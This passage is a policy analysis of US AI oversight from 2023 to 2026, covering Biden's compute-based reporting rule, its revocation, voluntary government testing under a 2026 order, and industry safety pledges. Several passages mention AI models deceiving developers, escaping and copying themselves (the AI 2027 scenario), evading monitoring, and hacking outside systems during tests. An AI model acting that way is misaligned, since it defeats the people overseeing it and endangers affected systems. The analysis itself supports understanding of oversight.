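By November Trump was conceding more. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. In the same remarks he opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). He met China's president, Xi Jinping, the same day, and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without going into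 what it meant. The next day Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", as quoted in *Trump on superintelligence* by the LessWrong writer jacquesthibs (2026). The post's title also quotes him saying of superintelligence that "it may be too super".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such a rule would stop commanders from handing decisions to a machine, but it would do little about a model that deceives its developers, the danger in *AI 2027*. Trump had moved in two months from ridiculing the warnings to negotiating over AI risk, but neither he nor Bessent described the risk as AI escaping control.

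### The employees' letter of July 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. Because competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

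The AI blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counted 1,224 signatories a day later. The software developer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. According to an early tally based on LinkedIn headcounts, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Most employees had not signed, so the letter is better evidence of what many senior researchers believed than of a consensus among staff.

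Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Outside experts said the third party might have to be the government, which could hold every company to the same rules at the same time and verify compliance. One OpenAI signatory noted that antitrust law is another obstacle, since competitors who agree to produce less may break it.

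Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, thought the statement was far too mild. He objected that the security measures and stronger oversight it mentioned would be nearly useless once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. He thought it should have said that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. thezvi mostly agreed on the substance but thought the word "stop" would have driven away many signatories.

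One signatory, Dean Ball, worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2025 and was the main drafter of Trump's AI action plan. He later joined OpenAI. Ball wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. He thought such a plan could start with only the United States and China.

Neither Nolan's report nor thezvi's survey of reactions includes a reply from a federal official. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the day after publication that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Trump posted in response to later warnings from executives, not this letter, but his posts leave little doubt about how he viewed slowing down at the time. Later that month, he and Xi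 agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The channel and the November guardrails overlap with the employees' request for international work, but neither was described as a way to pace research.

The clearest official support for coordinated pacing came from state lawmakers. In a statement the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. But they addressed the statement to the AI companies, and they had no authority over federal policy or foreign laboratories.

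### Did officials disagree, or did they not know?

One view is that officials were aware of these concerns early and simply disagreed with the scenarios. The best case for it starts with the 2023 order, which mentioned evasion of human control, and NSM-25, which mentioned automated AI development. Both predate *AI 2027*. Buchanan expected something like AGI within a few years. Vance had read *AI 2027*, and Sacks could summarise the argument for a rapid take-off and give reasons for rejecting it. Even Trump was responding to public warnings when he called them a conspiracy. On this view, officials heard the warnings and decided that losing to China, or burdening a booming industry, was the greater risk.

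The opposing case is that most of this evidence comes from a few people. *AI 2027* never claimed that nobody in government would see AGI coming, and most of the government could have missed it even if one adviser, one commission and one vice president did not. Many of Biden's informed officials also left in January 2025, and their successors were free to ignore what they had learned. Axios wrote that Mythos "threw Washington for a loop" when it arrived, which is hard to explain if leaders had expected AI to keep improving quickly. And Krishnan dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent less than a year before senior researchers at several companies warned that they might be close to automating their own work.

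Public statements are also imperfect evidence of what officials believed. Sacks was defending a policy of light regulation, and Buchanan was explaining policies he had helped to make. Some officials probably knew more than they could say, because part of the government's work on AI is classified.

The evidence suggests that more officials had heard the argument about AGI and loss of control than the scenarios assumed, but that the scenarios were closer to right about how many accepted it. By mid-2025, people at the top of the administration knew the argument. They had much less access to evidence that would have tested it, such as the companies' internal measurements of how much AI was speeding up research. An official without those figures could sincerely disagree with the argument and still be badly informed. By contrast, officials with quite different views became alarmed about hacking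 within weeks when a company announced a dangerous model and others could check its abilities.

### What happens when officials read the scenario

A scenario author predicts what officials will do given what they know, but publishing the scenario changes what they know. This affects the forecast that officials will underestimate AI much more than a forecast of chip production, because an official who reads the scenario and believes it no longer underestimates AI.

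If a scenario persuades enough officials, they may act earlier and prevent the events it describes, which would make the forecast look wrong. But *AI 2027* also portrays a close race with China, and a reader who finds the race more convincing than the loss of control may want to go faster. Vance's answer about pausing was close to the reasoning of the president in the race ending, who rejects a pause so that America keeps its lead. The interview doesn't show that Vance got this reasoning from *AI 2027*, and many people in Washington already thought this way.

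The same problem affects *Situational Awareness*. The congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI five months after Aschenbrenner predicted that people in Washington would be discussing one. If commissioners got the idea from his essay, the forecast partly caused their recommendation, which would make it weaker evidence that he had understood officials correctly. But the comparison with the atomic bomb was common enough that they could have thought of it themselves.

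After the employees' letter, Kokotajlo revised his published probabilities for how AI development might go and became substantially more optimistic that people would choose wisely, according to thezvi. He attributed the change largely to the letter, and partly to other evidence from the previous two months. Comparing *AI 2027* with later events therefore tests what its authors believed in April 2025, before Vance had read it and before the researchers building AI systems had asked the government for help.

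## Mandatory reporting under the 2023 order and its end in 2025

For about a year, the federal government required AI companies to give it some of the internal information that officials otherwise lacked. Biden imposed the requirement in section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which gave the commerce secretary 90 days to set reporting requirements. Much of the rest of the order concerned the government's own work, such as writing guidelines and hiring experts, but section 4.2 placed duties on private companies. Biden needed statutory authority for that, and he used the Defense Production Act.

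The Defense Production Act lets a president collect information from anyone "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department argued that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software were already building AI into their products, so officials needed to know which companies were developing the most capable models, how reliable those models were, and how well the companies protected them.

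### What companies had to report

The duty applied to companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. This meant a broadly trained model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could pose a serious risk to security or that someone could easily modify to do so. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the companies had to keep the government informed about:

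- current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous or faulty behaviour, and what the company had done to reduce the risks.

NIST was to write guidance on red-team tests, and until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on four dangers: helping non-state groups obtain biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run these tests, so a company that had never checked whether its model could copy itself had nothing to report on that point.

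Nobody can be sure how dangerous a model is before training it, so Biden's order used computing power as a stand-in for risk. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as additions or multiplications). The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

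Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted as large if its machines were in one data centre, were linked by a fast network, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

Section 4.2 gave officials no power to approve, delay or stop a model. Under the Defense Production Act, a person who wilfully withheld the information could be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. The fine would have been negligible for a company spending tens of millions of dollars on a model.

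### From chips to 10²⁶ operations

To estimate the total for a training run, multiply the number of chips by the top speed of each chip, by the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice, and by the length of the run in seconds. Suppose a company has 50,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The chips achieve 40% of that speed and run for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

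50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations

This run crosses the threshold on its 58th day, so the company would have to report it. With 10,000 chips, a run of the same length would perform only 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and reaching the threshold would take about 290 days.

The order set a separate threshold for clusters, 10²⁰ operations per second. The 50,000 chips have a combined top speed of 5 × 10¹⁹, half the threshold, so the company would have to report the model but not the cluster. A cluster exactly at the threshold would take 11.6 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at full speed, or 29 days at 40% of full speed.

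Whether a cluster reaches the reporting threshold also depends on the precision of the arithmetic, which Biden's order did not specify. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so counting 8-bit operations would put the same 50,000 chips almost exactly at the threshold. Commerce's proposed rule settled two other questions about counting, treating a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations and excluding the higher speeds that chips can reach by skipping zeros.

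### The first survey and the proposed rule

On January 26, 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, models of this kind. The Defense Production Act makes the answers confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how much officials learned from them.

In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule to turn this single survey into a regular duty. In a statement quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the department said it wanted to "keep pace with new developments in AI technology to bolster our national defense". Every quarter, companies would email the department about any plans for a training run or cluster above the thresholds in the next six months. The department would reply with questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. After a company's last such activity, it would have to confirm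 for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report.

Commerce also proposed to change the definition of a large cluster. The proposal would have raised the required networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines sit in one data centre. Dropping that condition would have stopped companies from avoiding the cluster reporting requirement by spreading their chips over several connected buildings.

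The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the model threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". The first reports must therefore have dealt mostly with clusters and future plans. One of the scheme's main advantages was that officials would learn about a large model before it existed.

Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. He did this under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law on national emergencies. Commerce proposed the rule in January 2024.

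The public comment period on the proposed rule for quarterly reports closed on October 11, 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. Commerce had finished neither rule when Biden left office. The reporting requirement therefore still rested on his executive order alone, and Trump could end it by revoking the order.

### The AI Safety Institute and NSM-25

Biden's order gave NIST much of the technical work on AI safety but did not mention a safety institute. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) in London on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, and Commerce set it up inside NIST. AISI had no statute of its own and no power to make companies cooperate.

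On August 29, 2024, AISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models "prior to and following their public release". The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier company. AISI and its British counterpart still published some results, reporting on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 in December. The reports covered hacking, biology and software development.

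Government staff could test models themselves under the agreements, but only if the developer had chosen to sign. Section 4.2 required every company above the threshold to report, but officials had to rely on what each company had decided to test.

NSM-25, which also covered military uses of AI, built on the voluntary approach and divided the testing among several agencies. These were its main testing duties:

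| Agency | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Test at least two frontier models before release, if developers cooperate | April 22, 2025 |
| AISI | Advise developers on how to test models and manage their risks | April 22, 2025 |
| NSA | Build a capacity for rapid classified tests of how models could aid cyberattacks | February 21, 2025 |
| Energy Department | Seek to build a similar capacity for nuclear and radiological risks | February 21, 2025 |
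| Energy Department, Homeland Security and AISI | Plan future classified tests for chemical and biological threats | April 22, 2025 |
| AISI | Report its findings to the president | July 21, 2025 |

AISI's tests were to cover hacking, chemical and biological weapons, autonomous malicious behaviour, and the ability to automate the development of other dangerous models. The last comes closest to the main concern in *AI 2027*. But every deadline in the table fell after Biden left office, so the work depended on officials serving a president who had promised to revoke the order it was based on.

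### The revocation

When Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, Commerce no longer had instructions to collect reports, and the proposed rule on quarterly reporting went no further. Commerce kept the legal power to require reports, because Congress had not changed the Defense Production Act and a 2012 executive order delegating the president's information-gathering powers to the department remained in force. Commerce could have sent AI companies another survey the next day, and a later president could restore the reporting requirement as quickly as Trump ended it.

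AISI and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also remained in place, since neither depended on the order. NSM-25 stayed in force pending its separate review.

On January 23, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. In it, he told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review all actions agencies had taken under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy of sustaining America's "global AI dominance". The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and the advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

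Trump objected that Biden's policies held back American innovation. He also objected on ideological grounds, and his new order called for AI systems free of "engineered social agendas". The Republican Party had already promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, which it said hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI.

Others questioned the legal basis. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, noted that section 4.2 rested on "a Cold War–era law" about national defence, but described the order as driven by wider worries about societal harm, including algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs.

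Defenders of the order replied that the reporting duty was light and gave the government information it could not otherwise count on getting. The burden was light by Commerce's own estimate, which was that the quarterly reports would take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies, about the annual work of two or three full-time employees. If 15 companies had reported, that would have averaged some 330 hours each. The estimate leaves out the risk that trade secrets might leak, and Commerce kept the right to ask about any activity that raised national security concerns. But these companies were among the richest in the world, and they could release their models without approval.

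The ideological objection hardly applies to section 4.2, the reporting section, which dealt with weapons, hacking, security and computing power. The order discussed equity and civil rights at some length, but in other sections. Trump could have kept section 4.2 and revoked the rest.

The legal objection is stronger. The Defense Production Act gives the government broad power to collect information, and surveying an industry that supplies the military is an ordinary use of it. It is less clear that Congress meant the act to cover a permanent duty to report whether a commercial product can replicate itself. No court had ruled on the question when Trump revoked the order.

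### The reporting duty and the scenarios

*AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* expected officials to take strong action only after a frightening demonstration or a theft by a foreign power. Biden imposed the reporting duty before either had happened, when almost no model was large enough to trigger it. Trump ended it just as models were reaching that size. Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 3, released four weeks after the revocation, at several times the reporting threshold.

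This sequence fits Aschenbrenner's scenario especially poorly, because he expected Washington's involvement to grow as the evidence did. Between October 2023 and January 2025, the models improved a great deal, but the government ended up with less power over their developers than it had at the start. The change of president explains this much better than anything officials learned about AI. Neither scenario gave much weight to the possibility that a new administration would undo the previous one's policies.

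*AI 2027* came out ten weeks after Trump revoked the order, and in its scenario OpenBrain owes the government no reports. In February 2027, the company's managers choose to brief officials on Agent-2, including staff from AISI, which had survived the revocation. If Biden's order had still been in force, OpenBrain would have had to report its safety team's finding that Agent-2 might escape and copy itself, because Section 4.2 covered tests for "self-replication or propagation".

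Such a report would have gone to the Commerce Department, which might not have understood its importance. The report would not have given anyone the power to stop OpenBrain, but more people in government would have known about Agent-2, and known earlier, because companies also had to report planned training.

In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, Congress brings back mandatory disclosure by requiring companies to give the Energy Department their frontier models' weights for testing. Biden's 2023 order had required companies to report only who held the weights and how they protected them, not to hand them over.

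### What the threshold would have caught

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain had trained its public model Agent-0 with 10²⁷ operations by late 2025, ten times Biden's reporting threshold of 10²⁶, and was building data centres for a training run ten times larger. If AI had developed that way, every important model would have exceeded the threshold by a wide margin.

Actual models were smaller. According to a note by the business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, but labels the figure speculative.

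Anthropic gave firmer information on December 4, 2026, when its chief science officer stated that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Many used considerably fewer operations, and the totals include the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to pace AI development by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training.

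Biden's threshold would therefore have missed most of that year's Claude models, but perhaps not the most dangerous ones. Another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, replied to backslashN that if only "most" models fell below 10²⁶, Anthropic's strongest, Mythos and Fable, could still have exceeded it. Mythos's hacking abilities alarmed officials in the spring of 2026. If it did exceed the threshold, Biden's order would have required Anthropic to report on it during training, before announcing it.

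David Sacks gave a much higher figure, roughly 10²⁷ operations, for the industry's leading models. He gave it on November 30, 2026, while objecting to a proposed safety cutoff of 10²⁵ operations because of its cost to smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Both statements could be true if a few very large models exist alongside many smaller ones. For Claude, Anthropic's account is the better evidence, because the company knows how much computation it used.

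Any fixed threshold also weakens as training methods improve. Nesov gave a hypothetical case in which a Fable model needs 3 × 10²⁶ operations and new methods then make training three times as efficient. A developer could then build an equally capable model with 10²⁶ operations, which is right at the threshold. After another threefold improvement, an equally dangerous model would need only about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the threshold.

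Biden had told Commerce to update the thresholds regularly, so the department could have lowered the one for models. Anthropic's figures suggest that it would have needed to do so to keep up with the frontier. But in 2024 the department expected to raise it instead. In its proposed rule, the department predicted that more companies would cross the threshold as AI advanced, and that updates to the thresholds might limit their number.

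The cluster threshold would probably have lasted longer. A company that trains many models, runs experiments and serves millions of users needs a lot of chips even if no single model takes 10²⁶ operations. Commerce would have kept receiving reports from the owners of those clusters, though the owner might be a cloud company if the developer rents its computing power. Once a developer had reported one large run, the department could also have asked about its other dual-use models.

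To pace AI development, Kaplan favours measuring what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building new systems, and having outside evaluators check the results. These measures track danger more closely than the number of operations used in training. But a company can calculate that number before training begins, while the evaluators must wait for a model to test. By the time they had tested one like Agent-2, its developer could already be using it to build the next.

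## Voluntary testing of new models, 2025 to 2026

After Trump ended the reporting duty, federal officials generally needed the developer's consent to examine an unreleased model. America's AI Action Plan, which replaced Biden's order, did not change that. Trump's advisers published the plan on July 23, 2025, and described it as a roadmap for winning a global race for AI dominance.

### The action plan and its first year

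The plan has three pillars. The first, on innovation, covers deregulation, research, worker training and the use of AI by businesses and agencies. The second covers data centres, chip factories and electricity. The third, on diplomacy and security, covers exports of American AI, controls on what rivals can buy, and the dangers of the models.

America's AI Action Plan said it was too early to burden AI with federal or state rules. It told OSTP to ask businesses which federal regulations held them back, and OSTP published that request in September 2025. But the plan also said that the most powerful systems might soon create new national security risks, through cyberattacks and through chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It recommended that CAISI lead tests of frontier models in partnership with developers, but did not require companies to submit models. It also acknowledged that the inner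 workings of these models were poorly understood, and proposed research on controlling them.

According to the Wilson Center, by August 27, 2026, the administration had completed a public output for seven of the plan's 103 recommendations, partly carried out 54 and begun work on nine. The center could not verify progress on the other 33 from public sources.

| Pillar | Delivered by August 2026 | Not yet delivered |
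|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Evaluations of several models; purchasing agreements with AI suppliers; shared computing for more than 600 research teams | A proposed financial market in computing power; evidence that agencies now buy AI better |
| Infrastructure | Four federal sites chosen for data centres; a fast-track permitting process in use; about $1.9 billion on offer for transmission upgrades | Completed data centres, new electricity supply or shorter waits for permits |
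| Diplomacy and security | An export programme with 78 applications; a statement on AI signed by 35 countries | A final choice of export packages; a new government-wide system for screening orders of synthetic DNA |

Agencies did best on recommendations they could satisfy by publishing something. They achieved less on those that required construction, money from Congress, or the agreement of companies and foreign governments. Testing falls somewhere between the two, because an agency can build a test by itself but needs a company to supply the model.

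### From AISI to CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had turned AISI into CAISI in June 2025, seven weeks before the plan appeared. He said officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The new name dropped the word "safety", and Lutnick directed the centre towards dangers its staff could demonstrate, such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. He also wanted it to look for hidden flaws and foreign influence in rivals' AI systems. Like AISI, CAISI worked through agreements with companies and could not compel anyone.

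The Wilson Center lists three evaluations that CAISI published in roughly its first year. They covered DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, the last in a preliminary assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute. All three models come from Chinese companies, whereas AISI's published tests in 2024 were of American models. The auditors took these evaluations as a sign that the government had a working evaluation unit, but they could not tell whether agencies used the results when buying AI or protecting infrastructure.

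The unit has always been small. Congress set aside up to $10 million for AISI in the 2024 budget, less than some companies spend on training one model. In November 2026 an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described AISI's successor as "tiny" and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. By then it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses Trump's preferred term for AI.

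According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), the White House had also asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department and is supposed to be independent. Reporting directly to the White House could get test results to decision-makers faster, but it could also discourage staff from reporting bad news about a company the president likes. With no published research, outsiders would have trouble noticing if this happened.

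### Mythos and the abandoned order

The administration's interest in testing American models grew sharply in the spring of 2026. The Wilson Center, citing people involved in the discussions, reports that Anthropic's leaders told the White House in March that their new system was an "unstoppable weapon". In April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found serious flaws in widely used software, many of them ten or twenty years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, California Insider reports.

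Anthropic said it had not trained the model specifically to do this. It said the ability had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them. If so, any company that kept improving its models would probably reach the same point, and officials could not deal with the danger by watching Anthropic alone. About a month after the announcement, CAISI signed its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

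White House officials also drafted an executive order. The draft, which Politico published on May 22, would have given the government access to the most capable models for 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but called off the signing after technology executives had already gathered at the White House for the ceremony, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). He said that day that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else, and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (quoted in binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). A consultant quoted by PPC Land (2026) attributed the delay to objections from industry, including from David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar".

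Trump signed Executive Order 14409 twelve days later, on June 2. The new text gave the government 30 days of access instead of 90, and Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) described it as friendlier to business for that reason. The critics had won a shorter review, but the order still provided for one. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, observed that any federal review of unreleased models was a large change for an administration that had begun by revoking Biden's order.

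Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step, according to Fortune (2026). On the same day, Anthropic said it had given another 150 organisations access to Mythos. The White House had earlier asked it not to widen access.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

Much of the order concerns defence against hackers. Agencies had 30 days to strengthen their own systems, and the Treasury had the same time to form a clearinghouse through which companies and officials could find software flaws, confirm them and distribute repairs. Section 3 of the order, in the text published by the White House, sets out the testing scheme, which officials had to design within 60 days:

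1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified benchmark, or standard test, of how well models can hack.
2. The director of the NSA decides how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others. A developer can ask for a ruling while its model is still under development.
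3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure such as banks, hospitals and utilities.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come weeks before the public can use the model. Press reports often described the period instead as a review before public release. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered the government a single week would still comply.

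Trump's order gives officials no veto. It does not specify what should happen if the NSA finds that a model is too dangerous, and it sets no penalty for a company that ignores the scheme. The clause ruling out compulsory licensing, permits and advance clearance applies only to section 3. It does not limit officials' powers under other laws, and ten days after the order the Commerce Department used one of those powers to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

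One reason to make the scheme voluntary was legal. Trump's order cited no specific statute. According to Just Security, a law and national security publication, courts would quickly have blocked a compulsory permit system without one or a new act of Congress. The Defense Production Act might have supported a requirement to hand over information, as Biden had argued in 2023, but requiring permission to release a product goes much further.

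The Congressional Research Service found several practical gaps in the order. It does not define a covered frontier model, and it provides no new money. The Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. If agencies collect details of powerful models and unpatched software flaws in one place, they also create an attractive target for spies and criminals.

Under the voluntary scheme, officials can test a model themselves, whereas Biden's reporting duty gave them only the company's account of it. But they learn about fewer things than they did under Biden, when companies had to tell officials about large training runs in advance.

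### The GPT-5.6 release and the August framework

OpenAI went through an early version of the process before officials had finished designing it. On June 26 it announced GPT-5.6, which it had planned to release to everyone at once. At the government's request, it started with a small group of partners and told officials who they were. The Yicai reporter 高 (2026) wrote in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* that officials had to approve each participant. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) reported that OpenAI complied but said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default. By July 8 the administration had approved a broad launch.

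The order provides for choosing partners jointly, but it gives officials no say over when a model becomes generally available. Approving the public launch therefore took the voluntary scheme beyond its written terms in its first known use.

In early July the administration was still discussing release standards with companies, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). On August 3, officials said they had met their August 1 deadline for the framework, but they would not disclose its contents or say when companies would start using it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and that the benchmark and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not.

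The next day, representatives of more than ten companies went to the White House to review the document with the Office of the National Cyber Director. They were still discussing whether to meet again to settle details, so the document may not have been final. Officials told them that the voluntary tests would not apply for now to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Lutnick shared the work, with no single official in charge.

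Before the meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what standards officials used to judge models. On September 9, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that campaigns for less regulation. They accepted that officials might withhold some parts for security reasons, but argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress needed it to write good legislation.

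CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework the next day. It remained unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models it covered, who had seen it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Little is therefore public about how officials have used the framework since August. The best-documented case is still GPT-5.6, which predates the framework.

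### The response to the summer's break-ins

The framework was completed less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and a few days after Anthropic first reported similar break-ins. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) presented the meeting in the context of these events. But Trump had set the framework's main features in June, including the 30-day limit and the focus on hacking. He was thinking then of people who might misuse a model, not models that break into systems by themselves. Officials may have changed the text in its last days, though nothing they have disclosed suggests they did.

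The framework would probably not have prevented the break-ins, because they happened during the companies' own tests, which the order gives officials no role in supervising. A government team with early access might have noticed reckless behaviour and warned the developer, but only if it was testing for more than hacking skill.

The administration's more direct response came on September 29, when Trump and technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies should set up:

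- Staff monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure that it does not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
- A separate internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

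The pledge about unintended hacking plainly refers to the summer's incidents. The second and fourth layers are also relevant to a common failure inside companies, managers overruling safety staff who raise a problem. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

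The accord creates no legal duty, and none of its four layers involves sending findings to the government, so a company could find a serious fault and report it only to its board. Trump called the document "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Sacks wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

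Trump also said that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety and that he would soon name a new official to lead AI policy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He had reason to show action, since 73% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. The accord left open turning its measures into law later.

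### Was the scheme too weak or too strong?

Critics faulted the testing scheme as either too weak or too coercive. Besides the risk that major developers would stay out, the Congressional Research Service warned that officials might define covered models too narrowly, or that the review might be too short to find the dangers. Others thought companies had no real choice. By June 26, a writer at the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation had argued in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order had in practice created an involuntary approval system.

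Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) makes the same argument from the left. He reasoned that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 because it had just seen what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic. He also warned that, without published rules, a president could approve a friendly company's model and hold back a competitor's, or give one political party early access and deny it to the other. He presented these cases as hypothetical.

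Both complaints can be right, because they concern different companies. A developer that the administration is watching closely may feel unable to refuse, while one that attracts no attention can stay out. Conner could only infer OpenAI's motives, but the company said it was acting at the government's request and against its own plans, which supports him. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy", in which officials intervened case by case without spelling out the rules.

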